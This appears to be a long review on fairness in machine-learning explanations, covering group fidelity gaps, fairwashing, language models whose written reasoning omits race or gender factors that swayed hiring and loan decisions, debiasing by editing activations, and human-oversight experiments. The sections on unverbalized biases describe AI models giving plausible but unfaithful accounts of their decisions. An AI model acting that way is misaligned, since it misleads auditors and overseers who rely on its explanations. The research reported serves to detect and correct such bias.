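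Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the effect on decisions by simulating a law school admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation for each applicant. Average fidelity was 85%, and they varied how far below that it fell for one sex. The larger the shortfall, the more the accuracy of the officer's decisions differed between men and women. They estimated that, with about 60,000 applicants a year in the US, unequal explanations alone could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions. But the simulation assumes that explanations influence the officer, and it takes the size of the effect from experiments on a different task. Nobody has tested whether real officers behave that way.

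### Why the gaps arise

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes of fidelity gaps by applying LIME to models trained on simulated data, where they could change one property at a time. The table gives the largest gap they found for a neural network under each condition.

| Condition in the simulated data | Largest gap, in points |
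|---|---|
| The disadvantaged group is a small share of the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a variable that affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| The training data cover only part of the disadvantaged group's range | 4.5 |
| Features relate to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |

The last condition would hold, for example, if longer working hours raised men's incomes more than women's. A likely reason for the large gap is that LIME's simple models are straight lines, which fit a group less well if the model being explained has learned a more complicated pattern for that group.

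Collecting more records from a small group would therefore do little about the largest source of unequal explanations. In the simulations, withholding the group label from the model widened the fidelity gap when the features related to the outcome differently in each group, while including the label widened the gap when they did not.

### Whether the gaps persist under other measures

Estimates of how common these gaps are range from under a fifth of cases to nearly three quarters. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on three tabular datasets. They found a statistically significant difference between groups in 18.5% of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and quality measure. The result depended heavily on the measure:

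- Fidelity differed in 31% of combinations on a test that adds noise to the features an explanation ranks as unimportant and checks whether the prediction moves.
- The number of features in the explanation also differed in 31%.
- Stability under small changes to the input differed in 14%.
- Consistency, meaning how similar repeated explanations of the same case are, differed in only 3%.

Some of these differences may be harmless. If a model uses more features for one group, a longer explanation for that group is accurate, and Dai and colleagues warn that making the explanations equally long could reduce fidelity.

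By contrast, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found significant differences between male and female texts in 72.4% of 5,040 tests. They applied six attribution methods to five language models. In 54.8% of the tests, the difference was both significant and at least a small effect by the usual convention.

Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Dai and colleagues compared five averages for one group with five for the other, so a difference counted as significant only if the two sets hardly overlapped. Dhaini and colleagues compared the scores of individual texts, so they could detect much smaller differences.

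In two of the four datasets that Dhaini and colleagues used, the model had to identify the gender in a sentence, so the explanations depended on words such as "he" and "she". In the other two, the tasks were to detect whether a sentence expressed a stereotype and to predict from COMPAS records, converted to text, whether a defendant would reoffend. The usual faithfulness tests found gender differences in 71.5% of runs on the stereotype task and 63% on the reoffending task. "Soft" versions of the tests, which fade each word according to its importance instead of removing it, found them in under 20% and under 40% of runs, respectively.

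Dhaini and colleagues cite evidence that the soft tests measure faithfulness more accurately because they avoid the unnatural text that deletion leaves. If so, the usual tests exaggerate the problem on tasks other than predicting gender. But the gaps did not disappear, and models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced sentences also produced them. A single measure on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that an explanation method is fair or unfair.

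### When a language model writes the explanation

Companies can use a language model to turn attributions into a letter that an applicant can read. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether these letters are equally good for different groups. They took 100 unfavourable decisions each from data on loans, employee turnover, school results and the bar exam, and had five language models explain the three features with the highest SHAP values. The models that made the decisions had no access to protected attributes.

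The most common mistake was to present a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller models, described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience seems better. Because 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had that much experience, the letters described the effect of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men.

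The language model was right just as rarely when the researchers told it that young employees were older, so the mistake did not depend on the group label. Withholding the protected attributes did not prevent such mistakes, and in one case it made them more frequent. GPT-4o mini stated 96% of women's feature values correctly when it had the attributes and 84% when it did not.

The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made few mistakes, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. But Sonnet gave some groups less information. In the bar exam data, the imagined decision was a rejection from law school. Sonnet stated that race and gender had played no role in the decision in 38% of letters to non-white applicants and 12% of letters to white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The letters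 were limited to 250 words, so the statement displaced other content. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when Sonnet was given their race and 28% when it was not. The statement is also weak evidence that a decision was fair, since it would be equally true of the bank model that uses only income and postcode.

Only the combination of an expensive model and withheld attributes produced no significant differences between groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues caution that their samples could not detect small differences. They also did not test whether the differences affected what applicants understood or did.

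*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) found that the justifications language models give for their own decisions also differ across demographic groups in length, tone and hedging. The size of these differences depended strongly on the model, and the difference in length was almost six times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Advice that costs one group more to follow

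An explanation can be accurate for everyone but more useful to one group. Suppose the bank that uses income and postcode tells each refused applicant what would have led to approval. The first table lists the bank's explanations.

| What a refused applicant would need | Group A (60 refused) | Group B (90 refused) |
|---|---|---|
| A higher income | 40 (67%) | 10 (11%) |
| A move to the north | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |
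| Both | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |

All of this advice is correct, so it would pass a fidelity test. But 89% of refused applicants in group B would have to move house, compared with 33% in group A. The bank might decide that telling people to move is unreasonable and restrict its advice to income. That would leave the high earners in the south, who are mostly from group B, with no advice.

Identical advice can also be harder for some people to follow than for others. Saving another $5,000 takes longer for people with less to spare each month, and someone has to decide whether to measure the burden in dollars, months or a share of income. Popoola and Sheppard count unequal ability to act on explanations as a separate form of unfairness, and comparing attributions between groups would not reveal it. In the example, rewriting the advice cannot fix the problem, because the unequal burden comes from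 the weight the model puts on postcode.

### What protects an auditor

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that people can deliberately produce explanations that present an unfair model as fair, a practice they called *Fairwashing*.

The most direct protection is a record of the real model's decisions and each applicant's group. From this record, an auditor can calculate that the bank approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B, whatever the stand-in shows. The auditor should choose which records to examine, because a company could supply an unrepresentative sample. The auditor may have to estimate group membership, as the online lending platform did. To calculate error rates, the auditor also needs outcomes, which are missing for refused applicants.

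Unequal approval rates do not show what caused them or whether they are justified. Explanations can help identify the cause if the auditor breaks them down by group, as with the postcode attributions of +0.06 and −0.06. The auditor should also choose the explanation method, since some methods still detect bias after a developer has trained a model to hide it from another method. Auditors should be equally cautious about a language model's account of its own reasoning, which can omit a factor that affected the decision.

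If a company offers a stand-in as evidence, the auditor should ask for its fidelity in each group and for separate counts of wrong approvals and wrong refusals. High fidelity alone is not enough. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading stand-ins could keep high fidelity on new groups of people, and often after a change of model too, so looking for a sudden drop in fidelity would miss many of them.

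An auditor who has only the stand-in's approval rates and its fidelity can still calculate how unfair the real model could be. In each group, the real approval rate can differ from the one shown by at most the share of decisions on which the two models disagree. Writing F for fidelity in each group,

|real gap − gap shown| ≤ (1 − F_A) + (1 − F_B).

Suppose the stand-in shows approval rates of 60% for group A and 45% for group B, as in the earlier example, and the company reports a fidelity of 95% in each group. The real gap must be between 5 and 25 points in group A's favour. If the company reports only an overall fidelity of 95%, all 50 disagreements could be in group B, where they could move the approval rate by 25 points in either direction. The real gap could be anything from 40 points in group A's favour to 10 points in group B's. The smaller the group, the less we can learn about it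 from an overall figure. If group B had only 50 members, the stand-in could be wrong about every one of them and still have an overall fidelity of 95%.

Aïvodji and colleagues calculated how fair or unfair a stand-in for a given real model could look at each level of fidelity. The wider this range is at high fidelity, the more room there is to mislead with a stand-in that looks fairer than the real model, and the less reassurance high fidelity offers. For a neural network, the range was wider on US income data than on COMPAS, so a stand-in deserves less trust on the income data. The calculation requires the real model's decisions and each person's group. Anyone with that data can measure the gap in approval rates directly, so the calculation is most useful for deciding how much weight to give an explanation that a company publishes for people who cannot see its records.

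## What language models leave out when they explain their decisions

A bank can also give a loan application to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it approves or refuses. This text, often called a chain of thought, serves as an explanation of the decision. The refusal letters in the previous section described the decisions of a separate model. Here the same model writes the reasoning and then the decision, so the decision can depend on the reasoning. But the model also has the whole application as input, and anything in it can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

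### Testing written reasoning with pairs of applications

A paired test can reveal such omissions. A researcher swaps one attribute, such as the applicant's name, as in a test of individual unfairness. If the decision changes, the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the attribute, which tests faithfulness. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) began this line of work by showing that written reasoning can rationalise a biased decision without revealing its cause.

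In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the test to hiring. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 real résumés from IT workers, with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each person. In one setting, the model chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. The decision flipped on 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning acknowledged race or gender in none of those cases.

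One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly for the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the military background against him and rejected him. Each explanation is plausible, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

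A single flipped decision proves little because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore need many pairs of prompts to see whether decisions flip more often in one direction than the other.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

In a manual test, the researcher has to guess which attributes matter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. They call a hidden factor an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

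- The factor shifts decisions. Changing it flips significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other.
- The model rarely cites it. The reasoning gives the factor as a justification in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

They tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The résumés were real and the other applications synthetic. The search had four steps:

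1. A language model read 30 applications for each task and listed attributes that might sway a biased person. It did not see the tested model's answers.
2. A second language model wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it. A third rejected attributes whose versions differed in other ways. This left 90 attributes for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.
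3. The tested model decided on the original applications. The search dropped any attribute that the model cited in more than 30% of its answers.
4. The tested model decided on the pairs in growing batches. The search dropped an attribute if the model cited it in more than 30% of flipped pairs, or if a significant result had become very unlikely.

The search required stronger evidence for each attribute when it tested more of them, since some would otherwise appear to matter by chance. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It used another language model to judge whether the reasoning cited an attribute, and these judgements matched those of human annotators 84% of the time.

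The table lists six of the biases the search found. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between the approval rates for the two versions.

| Version the model favoured | Task | Model | Shift | Flipped cases that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Female applicant | Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
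| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Flawless English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In the religion test, the two versions of each application differed by one sentence about the applicant's faith. For one application, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

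The 12.4% may understate how often the model cited religion when religion changed its decision, because the model's answers are partly random and it answered each version only once. The published significance test implies that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If random flips are equally common in both directions, about 260 were due to chance and 90 to religion. Even a model that cited religion whenever it changed the decision would then cite it in only about a quarter of flipped pairs, below the 30% threshold. The model cited it in about 43 pairs, so it still left religion out of at least half the decisions that religion changed.

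In hiring, the shifts ranged from about 3 to 5 points. Five of the seven models favoured female candidates, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Across all three tasks, every unverbalized gender bias favoured women, and every unverbalized bias involving race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities.

These findings overlap, since the search might test gender once by changing pronouns and again by changing first names. Only 35 of the 52 reported shifts have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. But the formula for these intervals ignores the pairing and treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants, which makes the intervals too wide. The other 17 shifts are therefore not necessarily false alarms.

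### Why counting unverbalized biases does not measure unfairness

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, which is not necessarily unjust. An employer might have a good reason to prefer a Spanish speaker, although the job description in the study mentioned no language. In a small follow-up with four other models, fluent Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, but none of these results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Grammatical errors in a loan application may also be a proxy for national origin, so a bank would have to decide whether they are a legitimate reason for refusal.

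A model that cites a bias in its answers is still biased. In a hiring test, English proficiency shifted one model's decisions by 21.5 points, far more than any unverbalized bias. The researchers excluded it from their search for unverbalized biases because the model cited it in 79% of its answers.

The search found no unverbalized biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, mainly because the model cited 69 of the 79 attributes too often for their effects to be tested. In some admissions decisions, it counted an applicant's background as adding diversity. In some loan decisions, it mentioned demographic details and called them irrelevant, which also counts as citing them. Grok's reasoning gives an auditor more to check, but the results do not show that its decisions were fairer.

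Models cite most of the factors that affect their decisions. In one test on loans, 107 attributes significantly shifted a model's decisions, and the model cited 104 of them often enough that the search for unverbalized biases excluded them. But of the 52 unverbalized biases found in total, 46 involve gender, race, ethnicity or religion.

The result of a paired test also depends on how the researcher signals a person's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for health, salary and legal advice, signalling race through first names, dialect, past conversations or an explicit label. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals led to more positive answers for Black users than for white users, and others led to the opposite. A test that swaps only names could therefore miss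 a bias that appears when people write in dialect.

### How realistic details brought bias back

Employers often try to prevent bias by telling a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement about equal opportunity. In simple tests, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models for a brief explanation before the decision removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

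The largest gaps were about 12 points, and all favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's description mentioned diversity, but deleting that language made little difference. An employer that tested only a simple prompt would have found almost no bias and then deployed a biased system.

### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model represents a word as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. After some rescaling, the difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

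How far a representation lies along the race direction indicates which group the model associates with the text. The edit moves every representation to the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original representation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the averages are 3 for Black people and 1 for white people, so b is 2. A representation at 3.4 moves down by 1.4, and one at 0.8 moves up by 1.2. Both end up at 2, and nothing else about them changes. The edit applies to every word at every layer while the model runs, so it requires no retraining.

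The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using synthetic scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It worked even when the only sign of race was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black or mostly white college, where removing names from the résumés would not have prevented the bias.

The next table shows changes in the models' scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and in the share of candidates they chose to interview in the realistic setting.

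| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the last row, where the interview rate for Gemma 3 12B rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size moves the average by at most 6 points, provided the new rate lies between the two old ones. The edit therefore probably also made the model more lenient, and an employer would have to check whether it still chose suitable candidates.

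### How far the edit can go

Karvonen and Marks's result is the strongest evidence so far that interpretability research can make a model fairer. Their edit depended on finding where the model represents race and gender, and it reduced bias when instructions had failed to. But the edit doesn't explain decisions to candidates or recruiters. If race no longer affects a decision, the model's written reasoning no longer leaves out its effect. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the reasoning became more faithful in other ways.

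The edit also requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models in the table, and an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it. The researchers edited only two attributes, each with two groups. Arcuschin and colleagues' search could suggest other attributes, such as religion, but developers would have to find and test a direction for each.

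The tests compared identical résumés, so they measured individual unfairness. They do not show whether the edit would narrow gaps in selection rates among real applicants.

Removing an attribute can also go wrong, according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), because the attribute may be entangled with information that the task requires, or because removing too little of it can create a false sense of protection. Brandl and colleagues' experiment with biographies shows that hiding gender from a model does not always narrow gaps in its performance.

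Results from similar edits vary. An edit by Nguyen and Tan, cited by Karvonen and Marks, roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly on differently worded prompts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested a related method, which shifts a model's internal activity to counter its preference for standard English. The method did better than the alternatives on every measure of bias in all six models, but it reduced one measure by only 7% to 21%.

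### Whether longer reasoning reduces or reveals bias

Reasoning removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings but not in the more selective one. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names but included languages, hobbies and volunteering that signalled ethnicity and gender. When models had to write two or three sentences before comparing two candidates, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups went from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall trend.

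The models in the Singapore study tended to favour résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian candidates, so the preference for minorities and women in the other two studies does not hold generally.

Recent models produce reasoning that is much longer than a few sentences. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared models built for long reasoning with similar models from the same developers, and varied how much reasoning they could do. The reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four model families, and no model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned for longer. The study tested cognitive biases, such as reacting to how a question frames the options, so the result may not apply to bias about race or gender.

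Comparing long and short answers can mislead readers about whether longer reasoning reduces bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values distort their numerical estimates. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured, so the first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

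Reasoning models seem more likely than other models to disclose some influences on their answers, but not all. Arcuschin and colleagues cite experiments by Chua and Evans that planted hints in questions, such as a professor's supposed answer. Reasoning models acknowledged the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for biases that had not been planted, comparing two models built from the same base, one of them trained to reason. In loan decisions, the search excluded about 97% of the significant attributes for each model because the model cited them. In this comparison, training a model to reason did not reduce the number of unverbalized biases, which was three for each model, but it changed some of them. The reasoning model favoured women, while the other favoured a formal tone.

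### Whether safety training causes or corrects bias

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain why the models they tested favoured women and minorities. Developers train models to avoid harming disadvantaged groups, and this training could overcorrect. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not test any model before and after safety training.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) made a similar comparison with ten open models. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and usually includes safety training. Each model chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, with names signalling race and gender and graduation dates signalling age.

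Post-training shifted choices towards Black and female candidates by 1.1 to 1.5 points on average, but a few models accounted for most of this. Gemma 3 selected Black candidates 7.1 points less often than white ones before post-training, and 0.2 points less often afterwards. Granite 4 went from 6.5 points less often to 1 point more often. Without these two models, the average shift on race was close to zero. In both, post-training mostly corrected a bias against Black candidates rather than overshooting. Nemotron Nano 3 went from favouring women by 3.3 points to 9.8, which fits the hypothesis that post-training overshoots.

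Age bias got worse after post-training. The models became 3.6 points less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Bone and colleagues traced the change in one family of models to the stage in which a model learns from example answers. They did not isolate safety training or examine the models' written reasoning, so the study does not show whether safety training makes models less likely to disclose a bias.

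### Results on models from late 2026

Arcuschin and colleagues, and Karvonen and Marks, tested models from 2025 or earlier that newer ones have since replaced. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs from 11 occupations. They added a name or a line stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, and had the models rate each CV on seven criteria to produce a score out of 100. No group's average score differed from the reference group's by more than 0.33 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

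The scores also varied between runs for the same CV. Repeated runs replaced about 30% of GPT-6 Luna's five-person shortlists and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, so a candidate's place depended partly on chance. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this instability can hide bias, but random variation largely averages out over 572 CVs. For GPT-6 Luna, it could hide an average difference of half a point but probably not one of several points.

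These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the newer models would pass the earlier tests. Rating candidates on fixed criteria may leave less room for bias than an overall yes-or-no decision. The study also did not vary the company details or selectivity that had brought bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. It did not check what the models wrote about their decisions either, so it does not show whether they would disclose a bias if they had one.

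## Whether explanations help people correct biased AI advice

Many organisations have a person review a model's recommendations before acting on them. An explanation can help the reviewer correct a bias only if she overrides wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. If she overrides ten and all ten were wrong, 90 of the final decisions are right. If she overrides ten at random, she will typically reverse eight right recommendations and two wrong ones, so only 74 of the final decisions are right.

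Several experiments have recorded what people decide when an AI gives them biased advice, which surveys about how fair a system seems cannot show. In most of these experiments, explanations did not help people correct the advice.

### Hospital clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) were to be causes.

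The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. These 457 are the clinicians who completed at least one case, according to the study's abstract. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the total as 572.

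One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap highlighted a relevant area of the lung. The biased model's heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

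Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps may help a little. But clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

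The Hospitalist reported that most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Jabbour had expected them to notice that the model was using the wrong part of the image and to stop relying on it. One possible reason they didn't is that, according to AuntMinnie, two thirds of them were unaware that patient demographics could bias AI. To recognise the bias from the heatmap, a clinician also had to see that the highlighted areas were bones, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of evidence of disease.

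The study used an online survey, so the clinicians could not examine the patients or consult anyone. The clinicians were also younger than average, and other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better. Because the main outcome was overall accuracy, the experiment shows that a biased model leads clinicians to wrong diagnoses, but it doesn't measure the resulting gap between older and younger patients.

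### When a proxy carries the bias

People may find a bias easier to correct if the explanation names the protected attribute. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). They asked 350 people in the US to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time or late. The profiles came from Prosper, a website for small loans, and the researchers added either the applicant's gender or college to each one. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, which made college a proxy for gender.

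Goyal and colleagues assigned genders to loan applicants so that women were less likely to have repaid on time, then trained models on these records. The models learned to rate women lower in one version and graduates of women's colleges lower in the other. Each participant judged ten applicants, received a disclosure about the model, and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. A participant could have equalised these rates by overruling the model for one woman it expected not to repay on time and following its other nine predictions.

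A bar chart showed 206 of the participants how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. The rest saw only the prediction. Everyone learned from the disclosure that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% threshold in US anti-discrimination guidance. Some of those who saw colleges also learned how strongly each college was associated with women.

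In the table, approving an applicant means predicting on-time repayment.

| Comparison | Profiles that showed gender | Profiles that showed college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none, before any disclosure | More people noticed unfairness, but they approved fewer women | No more people noticed unfairness, and they approved fewer women |
| Disclosure without explanations | No significant change | More people noticed unfairness if they learned which colleges were linked to women, but decisions did not change significantly |
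| Disclosure added to explanations | No more people noticed unfairness, but they approved more women | More people noticed unfairness, and they approved more women |
| Both together against neither | More people noticed unfairness, but the gap between men and women did not change significantly | The same |

The result in the first row is the strongest evidence against the idea that explanations help people resist bias. Explanations made participants follow the model's bias more closely, even when they had noticed it. In their written reasons, some participants without explanations judged colleges by their own impressions. With explanations, participants tended to adopt the model's view, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". This suggests that the chart gave them a reason for a refusal they might otherwise have questioned.

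Explanations also raised the participants' measured accuracy, but this gain depends on how the researchers built the data. The researchers had linked gender to repayment, so participants who held an applicant's gender against her were more likely to be counted as correct. When participants with explanations learned about the bias and the colleges, they approved more women, and for the same reason their accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

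Disclosure worked best with explanations, but it mainly reversed the harm the explanations had done. People who had both did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. Some participants still trusted the model after the disclosure, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Every participant received some disclosure between the two sets of applicants, so no group had practice alone for comparison. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, however, because participants without explanations went through the same steps and their decisions did not become significantly fairer. In every condition, participants using the model's advice treated men and women somewhat more equally than the model would have alone, but they reduced the bias less when they had an explanation and no disclosure.

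Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations.

### How highlighted words shift mistakes

In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the models that used gender and college made different predictions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, kept the advice the same and changed only the explanation. Their 600 participants read 14 short biographies, decided whether each described a professor or a teacher, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

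The researchers trained two simple models. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife" and the less obvious "dance" and "engineering". They then chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer. A third of the participants saw highlights from the first model, a third saw highlights from the second, and a third saw none. Both sets of highlights accurately showed which words the model had relied on.

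The mistakes in the advice all followed stereotypes about men and women:

| Person described | Advice | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Teacher (wrong) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Professor | 1 |
| Man, teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Man, teacher | Professor (wrong) | 3 |
| Man, professor | Professor | 3 |

Neither kind of highlighting made participants more accurate or better at telling wrong advice from right, but both changed which mistakes they made. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more of the stereotypical advice, for example by labelling more women as professors, whether or not they were. This narrowed the gaps in error rates between the men and women being classified. People who saw job-related words highlighted shifted towards the stereotypes, which widened the gaps.

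The gap between error rates for women and men can narrow without any gain in accuracy. Suppose someone accepts all the advice and gets 8 of the 14 biographies right. She misclassifies three of the four female professors and none of the male ones, and three of the four male teachers and none of the female ones, so the gap is 75 percentage points for each occupation. If she then grows suspicious and changes two women from teacher to professor, one correctly and one wrongly, she still gets 8 right. The gap for professors falls to 50 points because she now misclassifies two of the four women. The gap for teachers falls to 42 points because she now misclassifies one of the three women.

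The type of highlight people saw had a small average effect on how often they overrode the model. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that override rates differed by 4.5 percentage points between the groups that saw gendered and job-related highlights, or about 0.6 of a decision per person over 14 biographies. Participants who thought the model was less fair overrode it more often, but their overrides were no more accurate.

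Suspicion of gendered words led to fairer results in this experiment because all the mistakes in the advice followed stereotypes. If a developer had overcorrected a model so that it wrongly labelled female teachers as professors, the same suspicion could have widened the gaps. The experiment also shows how a developer could unintentionally discourage people from overriding biased advice. Replacing a model that uses gendered words with one that uses job-related words would make the explanations look better, even if the new model made the same mistakes.

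### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

The participants in these two experiments were members of the public. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They tested people who make such decisions for a living partly because EU law relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination by AI.

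The applicants were also real people. Beforehand, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in human resources earned money based on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had completed, and those in banking earned money based on how much one of theirs had repaid.

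Professionals were randomly assigned to three groups: 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model and 477 had advice from a "generic" one. The fair model did not use gender or nationality, while the generic model used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. They did not follow it very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice was still enough to change the pattern of their choices:

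- Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans.
- With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias on nationality remained.
- With the generic model, they discriminated against women, and the advice also counted against Italians.

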